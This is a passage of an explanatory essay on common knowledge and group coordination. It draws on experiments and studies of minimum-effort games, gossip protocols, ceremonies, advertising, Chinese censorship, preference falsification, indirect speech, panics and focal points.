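Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing. In the first round, 84 per cent of the students chose 7, and by the fifth, 96 per cent did. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 per cent were choosing 1 again within five rounds. Perhaps the students had learned little from the free version about who would choose 7 when it cost something.

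The experimenters also put some of the same students into pairs. Most pairs that stayed together reached an effort of 7, although the payoffs were the same as before and many of the students had just seen effort collapse in a large group.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Raising one's effort by a step costs $0.10 and returns $0.20 if everyone else chooses at least that level, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above one-half. A player in a pair therefore has to be more than 50 per cent sure of one partner, while a player in a group of sixteen has to be more than 95 per cent sure of each of the other fifteen, if they choose independently. A few cautious students are enough to pull the minimum down in the first round. The others then see that their extra effort was wasted and reduce it, and anyone who expects a further fall goes lower still.

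Crawford calls this doubt strategic uncertainty, because people can be unsure how others will choose even when everyone understands the game. He argues that the students adjusted to it sensibly from round to round. They mostly used past results to predict what the others would do next, but in fixed pairs they also seemed to use their own choices to influence their partner. A player in a pair can keep choosing 7 for a few rounds to encourage the other to follow. One student in a group of sixteen has little hope of doing that, so the contrast between pairs and large groups reflects this difference in influence as well as the number of people who might choose a lower number.

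Announcing more information would probably not have helped the large groups. In a few sessions the experimenters revealed everybody's choices after each round, and this seemed to make little difference. The announcements made it common knowledge that someone had chosen a low effort, which gave everyone a good reason to do the same.

The design is harsher than most real projects, because one person's low effort wastes everyone else's extra effort. The stakes were also modest, since students could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session. The students could not tell each other what they meant to do.

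### Messages and public information

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross (1992) let pairs of players announce their intentions before a stag hunt, without binding them to follow through. When neither player could make an announcement, nearly all pairs ended up in the worse equilibrium. When one player could, about half of the pairs reached the better one, and when both could, about nine in ten did.

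When only one player sends a message, the receiver learns that the sender intends to hunt stag, but the sender does not learn whether the receiver believes it. When both announce "stag", each gives and receives an assurance. Unlike the generals' confirmations, these messages could not get lost, and both players knew it, so one round made the announcements common knowledge. Still, neither player could be certain that the other would do what they had announced.

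One-way messages can work better than two-way messages when the players prefer different equilibria, like the two firms that each favour their own standard. Two-way messages work best for reassurance, when both players send the same message. In a disagreement, one player has to give way, but both may announce the equilibrium they like best. In an earlier experiment with such a game, the same economists found that the players nearly always coordinated when one of them sent a message, while messages from both helped much less.

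Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004) tested the theory of currency attacks in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. Members of a group chose between a safe payment and an attack that paid only if enough others attacked too. The reward for a successful attack varied. In some sessions everyone saw the true reward, and in others each person privately saw a figure with its own small error.

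Participants behaved in much the same way in both kinds of session, generally attacking when the reward was above some cutoff and playing safe when it was below. According to the theory of global games, private errors should lead everyone to the same cutoff, while public information should allow several equilibria and so make the outcome hard to predict. With public information, however, behaviour was not noticeably harder to predict. Groups settled on a somewhat lower cutoff and so attacked successfully more often, so public information seems to have helped them act together. But the participants played many rounds and had time to learn each other's cutoffs, while speculators in a real crisis may get only one chance.

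### How people depart from the theory

The strict theory fails most clearly where it rules out joint action altogether. Under this theory, a baker with third-order knowledge should stay with dinner rolls, because a butcher with private knowledge has too little reason to make hot dogs and the same reasoning carries up through each level of knowledge. About half of the participants ignored this argument or did not expect their partner to follow it. Either is enough to stop the argument from working, as Lederman's model of the e-mail players shows. The canteen players took the same kind of risk and were usually right about each other, as long as both arrived early enough. They failed to coordinate near the boundary, where one person had just enough time for coffee and the other did not.

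The collapse of the large groups does not contradict the theory in the same way, because common knowledge of the rules is compatible with everyone choosing an effort of 7 or everyone choosing 1. To predict which will occur, we need to know how much confidence people have in each other and how much confidence the action requires.

When the loudspeaker created common knowledge, participants tried the joint venture 85 to 90 per cent of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose each person joins independently at that rate. Two people would then both join 72 to 81 per cent of the time. If an action needed all sixteen people in a group, it would succeed only 7 to 19 per cent of the time, and people who foresaw this would be less willing to try. If it needed at least twelve of the sixteen, it would succeed 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

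## What does it cost to create common knowledge, and how does the cost grow with the group?

The loudspeaker in the market experiment cost the baker and the butcher nothing. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to provide a way to make the announcement, and people have to stop what they are doing and listen. Two people can create common knowledge with almost no effort, as the riders on the bus did with a glance. A thousand people cannot all exchange glances, so they need a meeting, a ceremony or a channel that everyone follows and knows the others follow, and they usually need to use it more than once.

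When a crew of four rows out of time, an annoyed shout can fix the problem in seconds because everyone in the boat hears it. An annoyed complaint to a whole country or industry reaches only some of the people concerned, and they can't tell who else has heard it. A large group's failure to coordinate is therefore poor evidence that its members are stupid or don't care, and getting angry at them usually doesn't help.

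The cost of creating common knowledge is only one reason why large groups fail. Their members may also be free riding, disagree about the goal, or be wrong about which outcome is better, in which case common knowledge only helps them coordinate on the worse one. The rules matter too. If each voter can choose only one candidate, supporters of a minor candidate have to guess how many others will support her, but that guess matters much less if voters can approve several.

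Where cost is the obstacle, it has several parts. Members give up time, and someone pays for the channel. People who were absent or joined later need to hear the message again, and somebody has to check that it got through. Every message also takes attention away from others. (People may lose something else when they can no longer deny what they said or heard.)

### Conversations, telephone calls and assemblies

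Suppose a group confirms a plan through a private ten-minute conversation between every possible pair of members. A group of 10 needs 45 conversations, and each member spends an hour and a half talking. A group of 1,000 needs 499,500 conversations, and each member takes part in 999 of them, which would fill more than four 40-hour working weeks.

There are much cheaper ways to spread information. In the gossip problem, a mathematical puzzle from 1971, each of *n* people knows one piece of news, and two people who talk on the telephone tell each other everything they have heard. *Greedy Gossiping* (2025) describes a simple scheme in which everyone calls one organiser, who then calls back everyone except the last caller. This takes 2*n* − 3 calls, only one more than the minimum for groups of four or more. The table compares the total time that all members spend:

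| Method | 10 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| **Every pair talks** | 45 conversations, 15 hours | 499,500 conversations, 166,500 hours |
| **Calls through an organiser** | 17 calls, about 6 hours | 1,997 calls, about 666 hours |
| **One-hour assembly** | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |

Calls through an organiser take less of the group's time than an assembly, although the organiser of the larger group would spend 333 hours on the telephone. But the calls create less common knowledge. *Common Knowledge in a Logic of Gossips* (2017) shows that what two callers tell each other becomes common knowledge between them. The other 998 people learn nothing from that call about what either caller knows.

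Further calls can tell people what the others know. *Everyone Knows that Everyone Knows* (2020) studies schemes that continue until every member knows that every member has all the news. A scheme described in *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* (2019) produces mutual knowledge of depth *k* in (*k* + 1)(*n* − 2) calls. For a thousand people, that is 1,996 calls for depth 1, 2,994 for depth 2, and another 998 for each further level. Each level takes more calls in a larger group, and the number of levels is unlimited.

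A one-hour assembly takes an hour of each member's time however many attend. Even a large assembly can easily make a plan common knowledge, because those present can see one another listening. But as the group grows, each person has less time to reply. In an hour, ten people have six minutes each to say whether they will take part, while a thousand have 3.6 seconds each. To make its members' willingness to carry out the plan common knowledge too, a large assembly needs something quicker than speeches, such as a show of hands.

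### Why friendships do not scale

A group can save some of this effort if its members already talk to one another. Chwe imagines four people who will each act only if at least three of them do, and who tell their friends so. If the friendships form a square, each person has two friends but doesn't know the person opposite. Everyone then knows of three willing people, including themselves. But nobody knows whether either friend knows of a third willing person, so nobody acts.

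Now suppose three of the four are friends with one another, and the fourth is friends with only one of them. There are still four friendships, but each of the three knows that the other two have also heard from each other, so those three act.

A network that spreads news quickly may therefore be bad at creating common knowledge. Acquaintances carry news further than close friends, because close friends tend to know the same people. Chwe compares two networks of thirty people in which everyone hears from three others. After four steps, a person has heard from about a third of the group in the close-knit network and from almost everyone in the scattered one. But in the scattered network, a person's contacts rarely know each other.

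The sociologist Doug McAdam found a related pattern among people who volunteered for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Those with a close tie to another potential participant were more likely to take part, while looser ties made no difference. But the effect of close ties disappeared in a later analysis that also included which organisations people belonged to. Chwe suggests that close ties and membership may both be signs of belonging to a group whose willingness to take part is common knowledge. He proposes testing this by asking participants whether their friends knew each other.

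Liddell and DeDeo (2015), in *Common Knowledge on Networks*, simulated groups of 100 people with an average of eighteen contacts each. Under one rule, people acted only as part of a large enough circle in which everyone was in touch with everyone else. Some people could then take part often and others hardly ever, with an advantage for those whose contacts knew one another. Participation was much more equal when people copied what they saw others do.

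Such circles cannot grow very large, because every pair of members needs a relationship. A circle of ten needs 45 relationships, and someone with eighteen contacts cannot belong to a circle of more than nineteen. A group of a thousand therefore needs some kind of public event to create common knowledge.

### Ceremonies, repetition and newcomers

Many societies have put great effort into such events. Monarchs in sixteenth-century England, fourteenth-century Java and nineteenth-century Morocco toured their countries in elaborate processions. Chwe argues that people are more willing to accept a ruler if others do, and a procession lets each onlooker see the rest of the crowd. Only so many people can stand in one place, so the monarch moves on, and onlookers know that people further along the road will see the same procession. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz explained these tours by their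 symbolism, which linked the ruler to the society's deepest beliefs, but Chwe objects that this does not explain why the crowds had to be so large.

Ceremonies also need repeating. Suppose each person has a 10 per cent chance of missing each announcement. To be 99 per cent sure that everyone has heard it at least once, a group of ten needs three announcements, a group of a thousand needs five and a group of a million needs eight. The number rises slowly, but the calculation assumes that each absence is independent. In practice, people who miss the first announcement are often the ones who miss the next, so repeating it through the same channel may never reach them.

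A group that keeps gaining new members has to keep repeating its announcements. If a fifth of an organisation's members leave each year and others replace them, only about half of the members will have heard an announcement made three years earlier. Briefing the newcomers separately tells them what was said, but it doesn't show the existing members that the newcomers know. Everyone has to hear it again together, including those who already know it. Chwe sees this as one reason to perform a ritual the same way every year, since the young can then be confident that they are hearing what their elders heard, and the elders can be confident that the young will know it too.

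Some rituals also include a check that people are listening. When a congregation answers a preacher aloud, each member can hear that the others are following. A fixed order of words helps too, because someone who stops listening for a moment can still work out what the others heard.

These examples fit Chwe's theory, but they do not test it against explanations based on meaning or emotion. A better test keeps the message the same and changes only how public it is. Chwe describes one in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*. A radio soap opera influenced its audience when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, and apparently only then.

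### What advertisers pay for a shared audience

Television advertising allows a rough estimate of what publicity is worth. Chwe calls a product "social" if people are more likely to buy it when others do. Examples include computers such as the Macintosh and also beer, because a host may want to serve a brand that guests already know and like. Viewers of a very popular programme know that many other people are watching. If that knowledge helps sell social products, their makers should be willing to pay more per viewer for large audiences than makers of bleach or batteries are.

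He compared 119 brands that advertised on the three main US networks in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989, using estimates by the ratings company Nielsen:

| Average for each type of brand | 18 social brands | 101 other brands |
|---|---|---|
| **Audience per commercial** | 7.1 million households | 5.6 million households |
| **Cost per thousand households** | $10.20 | $5.40 |

Much of the difference in cost reflects who was watching. When Chwe adjusted only for the month, social brands paid $4.29 more per thousand households. The gap fell to $1.17, or about 20 per cent, when he also adjusted for viewers' age, sex, income and location, and for the share of households that saw at least one of the brand's commercials that month. In a separate calculation with the same adjustments, an average audience larger by 2.6 million households went with a 10 to 15 per cent higher cost per thousand.

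Large audiences may be expensive for reasons unrelated to common knowledge. Small audiences may overlap, as Reisinger, Ambrus and Calvano point out, so one large audience can include more different people than several small ones. Chwe's adjustment for how many households a campaign reached should remove much of this effect. Viewers may also remember commercials on popular programmes better, or take an expensive slot as a sign of quality, but neither explains why makers of social products in particular would pay for these slots. Perhaps they advertise so much that they run out of cheap slots, but Chwe found that many other brands spent similar totals and still paid much less per household.

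*Advertising and Coordination in Markets with Consumption Scale Effects* offers another explanation of how advertising coordinates buyers. In this model, consumers who have seen no advertisement for a product conclude that it probably has low value, so firms advertise to avoid that impression. Advertising works this way even if nobody can observe how much a firm advertises. The model could explain why makers of social products advertise heavily, but under it they would have less reason to prefer one large audience to several small ones.

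The biggest weakness is the sample, since 13 of the 18 social brands were beers. Chwe acknowledges that he may have measured something about beer drinkers. Camera and razor makers paid about as much per household as the social brands, although he did not count their products as social.

Commercials during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season and the most popular regular programme on US network television, cover a wider range of products. Chwe counted 86 commercials for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars between 1989 and 2000, but only two each for batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal. In 1999, the job-listings site Hotjobs.com spent half its yearly revenue on a single Super Bowl commercial. Job seekers and employers each find such a site useful only if the other group uses it.

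The journalist Tim Noah called Super Bowl advertising a waste of money, because advertisers could reach up to 60 per cent more adults aged 18 to 49 for the same price by combining other slots. Nyhan (2005) cited Chwe and replied that Noah had overlooked the value of an audience whose members know that the others are watching. If so, some advertisers accept a much smaller audience in return for common knowledge.

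### How little a large group can attend to

Even when sending messages is free, a group can take in only so much. *You Get About Five Words* suggests that this limit tightens as the group grows. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day exchange more than four million words in a year. Ten people might all read a couple of books, a hundred might read the same few blog posts, and a thousand might read one post. Anyone trying to coordinate many thousands of people has about five words. The essay's numbers are admittedly made up, so they illustrate only the direction of the effect.

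A reader on another site, where the essay appeared as *You have about Five Words*, objected that at least a thousand members of the effective altruism movement had probably read a book's worth of the same material. That is a fair objection to the figure for a thousand people, but a community builds up shared reading over years, and an organiser who needs everyone to act on something new next month can't count on having that much time.

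*Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) gives a more precise account of why organisations focus on a few things. In its model, each worker has one task and receives news that affects it. Responding to the news improves the worker's own task, but colleagues whose work has to fit with it will be out of step unless they hear about the change in a meeting. Total meeting time is limited, and the more of it is spent on a task, the more likely each colleague is to take in the message.

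The more likely colleagues are to hear about a change, the more freely a worker can depart from the agreed plan in response to news, and the more useful it is for colleagues to listen. When time for communication is short and tasks are equally important, it is therefore best to divide that time equally among a few tasks and spend none on the rest, which follow fixed plans because colleagues would not hear about any changes.

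For example, suppose that a mismatch with any one colleague matters as much as a failure to respond to news. If there are *n* tasks and each colleague has a chance *m* of missing the message, a worker should make 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*m*) of the change that the news would otherwise justify. Suppose also that a colleague would miss the message only about once in 400 times if the whole meeting were about one task. The best arrangements are then:

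| Tasks in the organisation | Tasks discussed | Response to news, if discussed | Response to news, if not discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 3 | 65% | 20% |
| **20** | 2 | 51% | 5% |
| **100** | 1 | 80% | 1% |

As the organisation grows, it discusses fewer tasks, because each change affects more colleagues. Better communication technology lets it discuss more. The model is optimistic in assuming that all the workers want the same thing, and that colleagues only have to hear about a change, not know that everyone else has heard too. But it also assumes that meeting time stays fixed as the organisation grows, whereas a larger organisation might hold more meetings.

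### Choosing what to pay attention to

In that model, a designer decides what everyone will hear about. In *Knowing What Others Know*, Hellwig and Veldkamp (2009) study people who decide for themselves. Like the investors in Morris and Shin's example, these people want to be close both to the truth and to the average of what others do, and each can pay for more information before acting. People who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, so a piece of information becomes more valuable to each person as others acquire it.

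The example in Hellwig and Veldkamp is a newspaper. Everyone gets the same copy and chooses which pages to read, but a page creates shared information only if others read it too. If readers give equal weight to being close to the truth and being close to the average, Hellwig and Veldkamp's formula implies that a page everyone else reads is worth four times as much to a reader as an equally informative page nobody else reads.

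This gap allows many equilibria. Depending on how informative the pages are and how much effort they take, everyone could read 30 pages in equilibrium, or 70, or any number in between. Nobody would gain by reading a 31st page when everyone else stops at 30, or by skipping the 70th when everyone else reads it. The equilibria can also differ in which pages people read, since any equally informative set would work as well if everyone chose it.

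The result depends on the information being at least partly shared. If each person instead pays for independent research and can choose any level of accuracy, there is only one equilibrium. *Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) compares several models of such choices and again finds multiple equilibria when people choose how much public information to observe. Denti (2016) notes that most models of this kind, including Hellwig and Veldkamp's, restrict how people can adjust what they learn.

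A group may therefore face a coordination problem over where to look before it can solve the one it cares about. People who already follow the same newspaper or attend the same annual meeting have solved the first problem. A new channel with equally good content starts at a disadvantage, because each person has little reason to follow it until the others do.

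## When do people avoid or suppress common knowledge?

Some people lose out when a fact becomes common knowledge. When the boy in the story shouts that the emperor is naked, the crowd can already see it, but the shout shows each onlooker that the others see it too. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) argue in *The logic of indirect speech* that this frees people to challenge the emperor. A ruler may therefore work hard to prevent such shouts. Ordinary people also avoid common knowledge, by keeping quiet about opinions they think are unpopular or by hinting at things they could say outright. Sometimes common knowledge harms everyone who has it, by coordinating them in a riot or a run on the shops.

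### What governments delete

A million people complaining at home pose little danger to a ruler until each expects the others to come out into the street. If rulers see the threat this way, their censors should worry more about news of gatherings than about insults.

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied censorship on Chinese social media. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 websites before the censors had read them, then repeatedly checked whether they were still online. The posts covered 85 topics, from a video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. Censors removed about 13 per cent of all posts. Topics the researchers expected to be highly sensitive lost 24 per cent, not much more than the 16 or 17 per cent for the rest.

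The kind of event people were discussing mattered much more. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of posts on particular topics and traced each burst to an event. They compared the share of posts that censors deleted during each burst with the share deleted at other times. When the event involved a protest, a crowd or someone who had organised protests before, the share rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point in bursts about government policy and by 4 points in bursts about other news.

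Chinese censors deleted about 80 per cent of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou, whether the posts supported the state or criticised it. They deleted about 10 per cent of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, again regardless of the writer's view. They left up a post that called a city government shameless and said its officials all had mistresses, but deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's treatment of people whose homes it had demolished.

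The criticism that stayed online was public too, so the censors were not preventing common knowledge of discontent. But someone deciding whether to join a protest needs to know what others will do, and they can learn much more about that from news of a crowd already in the street than from an angry post about corruption. Deleting such news also keeps people from learning where to go, however, so the pattern of deletions does not prove that the censors were thinking about what citizens know of one another.

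Later work casts doubt on how freely people could criticise. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* points out that many of the sampled posts coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked for critical comments on its proposals. Those posts are weak evidence that the state tolerates criticism it hasn't invited. Shao, in *The Dilemma of Criticism*, ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals and found that censors tend to tolerate complaints about the government's performance but block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. However, King and colleagues quote an uncensored post that accused the party of breaking its promise of democracy.

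King and colleagues also have no data on what people were too frightened to write, and they expect violence, threats and the resulting self-censorship to be the most important things their method misses.

### Hidden opinions and sudden revolutions

The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution around self-censorship. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting something other than what one privately prefers. In the model, people choose a public position by weighing how others will treat them against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. Their treatment improves as more people take the same position, and their discomfort grows with the gap between their public and private views. They ignore their effect on the government's survival because one person's support makes almost no difference to it.

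Let *x* be how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people they expect to support it publicly. In the simplest version, *x* and *S* count equally and linearly. Siding with the opposition is worth *S* + *x*, and siding with the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), so the person joins the opposition if *S* is at least 1 − *x*. Someone with an *x* of 0.9 will join once they expect a tenth of the population to support it publicly.

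Suppose a town has ten people whose private support for the opposition is 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0.1. Their thresholds, Granovetter's term for how many others must act before a person will, are 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Five of the ten privately prefer the opposition, but nobody will go first, so all ten publicly support the government.

Then the police beat up the brother of one of the two people with a threshold of 1. Her private support rises from 0.9 to 1, her threshold falls to 0, and she protests alone. The other person with a threshold of 1 joins her, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. The other nine have not changed their private views, and four of them still prefer the government they are protesting against.

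| Thresholds in a group of ten | Number who end up protesting |
|---|---|
| **1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9** | 0 |
| **0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9** | 10 |
| **2 for everyone** | 0 |
| **0 for one person, 2 for the other nine** | 1 |

In a group where everyone has a threshold of 2, each member's private support for the opposition is 0.8, so the group is much angrier than the town. Yet nobody protests, and if one member starts alone, nobody follows. An accurate secret poll would therefore be a poor way to predict which group is about to revolt.

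The town could also have revolted without the beating. If the two people with thresholds of 1 had each been sure that the other would come, they could have started together and the rest would have followed. This gives a government reason to fear even a small circle of friends who trust one another. Kuran uses the theory to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn to repression, sometimes against people who risked their lives for the revolution. The new leaders remember how quickly support for the previous government vanished.

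The theory explains why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. At the start of 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see revolution in Russia. The tsar fell within three months. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, directing the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would probably survive. Kuran later applied the same explanation to Eastern Europe in 1989, arguing in *Now out of Never* (1991) that people who hid their hostility gave their governments "an aura of invincibility".

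These cases fit the theory but are hard to use as tests of it. After a revolution, people have good reason to say they always opposed the old government, as the four reluctant protesters in the town might. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer simulation in which a refined version of the theory produces rare but sweeping revolts. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it brought down the Shah.

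### What Saudi men thought their neighbours believed

A better test measures private opinions before anything changes. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many others in their group had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

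The researchers next showed a randomly chosen half of the men how their group had really answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men to ask what their wives had done since:

| Outcome | Men who did not see the answers | Men who saw the answers |
|---|---|---|
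| **Signed his wife up** | 23% | 32% |
| **Wife applied for a job outside the home** | 6% | 16% |
| **Wife had an interview for one** | 1% | 6% |

The increase in sign-ups came from the men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. The number of wives with jobs outside the home did not rise significantly, although the study was too small to rule out an increase. The later results also rely on husbands' reports, and the researchers had lost about a quarter of the men by then.

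A second experiment gave similar information directly to women. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. It told some of the women that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of these women, 33 per cent chose the mall job, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

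The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked half of the men in the national survey only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. Support measured this way was 80 per cent, almost the same as with direct questions.

Neither experiment created common knowledge. In Riyadh, only half of the men saw the answers, each on his own phone. Those who saw them learned that their neighbours were less likely to disapprove of them than they had feared, and for some men that was enough. But a neighbour who still thought that everyone else disapproved might criticise a man in public to fit in. An announcement to the whole room could have reduced that risk too, but the researchers did not try one.

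Silence seems to sustain such mistakes. In another national survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by much more than men who discussed it often. A man who expects disapproval has reason to avoid the subject, and his silence leaves his friends with the same false impression. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that students at a university in Riyadh also underestimated support for women working. But the pattern was very different for questions about how women's work affects their families, so people who misjudge others' views on one question may not misjudge them on related ones.

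### Hints, bribes and deniability

In private life, people often avoid common knowledge even when both sides understand each other. Pinker and colleagues imagine a driver stopped by a police officer for running a red light. The driver can say nothing and take the ticket, openly offer a bribe, or ask whether there is some way to settle the matter on the spot. A corrupt officer will take the hint. An honest officer will understand it too but will just write the ticket, because innocent drivers sometimes say similar things and an arrest that fails in court could hurt the officer.

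Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200 and an arrest would cost the driver the equivalent of $5,000. The driver's average cost then depends on how many officers are honest:

| Share of honest officers | Say nothing | Offer openly | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | $200 | $149 | $53 |
| **50%** | $200 | $2,525 | $125 |
| **90%** | $200 | $4,505 | $185 |

When half the officers are honest, the driver's best alternative to hinting is to say nothing, so deniability is worth $75. When only 2 per cent are honest, the best alternative is an open offer, and deniability is worth $96. Corrupt officers also gain, because drivers would rarely risk an open offer. With these numbers, an open offer is worthwhile only if fewer than about 3 per cent of officers are honest. The public loses, because hints make bribery possible where an open offer would be too dangerous.

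The result holds only if honest officers need plainer words than corrupt ones do before they act. If plainer words made both kinds more likely to act, steadily and at the same rate, the driver's best choice would always be silence or an open offer.

Hints can be useful even when nobody risks arrest. A restaurant critic who had to bribe his way to a table for a magazine article dreaded being turned down, so he hinted at a bribe by asking whether there might be a cancellation. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, argue that people in such cases hint to avoid emotional penalties rather than legal ones. If the critic offered the bribe openly, he would be treating the head waiter as someone with a table to sell, and both men would feel awkward if the waiter refused.

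Hints are most puzzling when everyone understands them. Harry asks Sally whether she would like to come up and see his etchings, and she declines. Both know that he was proposing sex and that she turned him down. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she missed the point, and Harry may wonder whether Sally thinks he missed her refusal. These doubts let them go on behaving as friends. If he had asked outright, his proposal and her refusal would have been common knowledge, and carrying on as before would have been much harder.

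Deniability helps both of them, because he avoids an open rejection and she avoids having to give one. A veiled threat helps only the person making it. A gangster who tells a shopkeeper that it would be a shame if something happened to the shop can frighten him without giving him much evidence to take to the police.

Pinker and colleagues offer a theory and predictions but no experiment. They predict that after a plain statement, people should be as sure of what each thinks the other understood as they are of the statement's meaning. That is probably too strong, since participants in De Freitas, Huang and Pinker's later study lost some confidence at deeper levels of reasoning about each other's knowledge, even after public events. Plain speech may also leave some doubt at those levels, though probably much less than a hint does.

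### When common knowledge starts a panic

The process that draws people into a protest can also draw them into looting. Granovetter notes that the chance of arrest falls as a riot grows, so someone who would never break a window alone may do so in a large enough crowd.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, a false rumour spread through the Chinese province of Zhejiang that the iodine in salt would protect people from radiation, and people rushed to buy salt. The panic buying had nothing to do with politics, but posts about it were among those censors deleted most heavily, especially on local websites. King and colleagues infer that the censors object to any collective activity started by anyone other than the government. They did not examine whether the deletions calmed the shoppers.

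People can join such a rush without believing the rumour. Suppose a shop serves 1,000 households, has 200 packets of salt and normally sells 100 a week. Every household has heard the rumour privately, doubts it and assumes that few others have heard it. Nobody buys extra, so the shop has about 100 packets left at the end of the week.

Then the local radio station reports the rumour. Each household now knows that the others have heard it, and that the others know this too. A household that expects more than 100 others to buy an extra packet should expect the shop to run out, so it has reason to go early and buy extra itself. Once more than 100 households reason this way, the shop does run out, even if none of them believes that salt protects anyone. A broadcast denying the rumour could have the same effect if listeners doubted that others would believe the denial.

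Bank depositors may worry privately for weeks without withdrawing their money, until a queue forms outside a branch. Everyone in the street can then see that people are withdrawing money, and that others can see it too. Because the bank cannot pay everybody at once, even a depositor who thinks its loans are sound may be wise to join the queue.

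## What can move a group to the better outcome besides a public announcement?

A group can also reach the better outcome if its members share a hint about what to do, follow someone who goes first, or change the rules so that each needs less confidence in the others. These methods differ in how much people must still know about one another and in their drawbacks.

### Focal points

In the 1950s, Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not discuss the time or place. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. The place need not be convenient, as long as each person expects the other to see it as the obvious choice.

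In an interview with the Richmond Fed (2005), Schelling explained why Grand Central had been the obvious place to meet in New York. Most male students in New England went to men's colleges and most female students to women's colleges, so couples often met in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer. A focal point lets people coordinate without talking only if they already share the background that makes it stand out, and expect each other to share it.

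In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared what people pick when they have no reason to match anyone with what they pick when they are trying to match a partner. When asked for a number, people with no reason to match may give a favourite, while people trying to match tend to choose 1. Answers differed clearly between the two conditions on only some of the questions. But according to *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), later experiments have widely replicated the main finding that people easily find focal points when they don't mind which option they match on.

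Even a slight conflict of interest weakens the effect. In the experiments described in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. X was the more obvious choice. In some versions one player earned slightly more from matching on X and the other from matching on Y:

| Payoffs from a match | Share who chose X | Chance that two random players match |
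|---|---|---|
| **$5 each** | 76% | 64% |
| **$5 and $5.10** | 52% | 38% |
| **$5 and $6** | 48% | 46% |
| **$5 and $10** | 48% | 47% |

Players who tossed coins would have matched half the time. With ten cents at stake, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than their partners did, so the pairs often failed to match. With a dollar or more at stake, most players in both positions chose the option that paid them more.

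Hints have some influence even when interests conflict. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which two players earned £10 by pooling four aces and then each demanded a share. When both had contributed two aces, 95 per cent of players demanded £5. Of the players who had contributed only one, 48 per cent demanded £5 and 33 per cent demanded £2.50.

People also overlook focal points they could use. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that players readily matched on an option that differed in kind from the rest when no option was prominent, but not when some options were prominent.

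A focal point is least useful against people's doubt that others will cooperate in a stag hunt, because the better outcome already stands out. The students in Van Huyck and colleagues' large groups all knew that they would earn the most if everyone made the highest effort, but they doubted that everyone would.

### Going first

In a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, suppose one hunter takes up his post in plain view and cannot leave it again. The second hunter now gets 4 from joining him and 3 from chasing a hare, so she joins. He can foresee this and expects 4 too. She needs no theory about what he believes, because she has seen what he did. He has to think it more than 75 per cent likely that she will see him and follow, but the chain of beliefs stops there. (In a prisoner's dilemma the same move would fail, because the second player would still do better by defecting.)

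Choosing in sequence works less well as the group grows. Suppose ten hunters choose one after another, and the hunt fails if anyone leaves. The tenth sees nine others at their posts and can join without risk. The ninth depends on one more person, and the first depends on nine. If each hunter independently follows with the same probability, 75 per cent is enough for the ninth to join, but the first should start only if it is at least about 97 per cent. Everyone would need that same 97 per cent if all ten chose at once, so choosing in sequence reduces the risk for later hunters but not for the first.

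Doubts about the payoffs also make moving first less effective. If a hare is worth 5 to some hunters, a first mover should hunt hares himself if he thinks there is more than a one in four chance that his partner is one of them. The partner may also doubt that there is a stag. She should join only if she is at least 75 per cent sure there is one, and seeing one man at his post may not persuade her.

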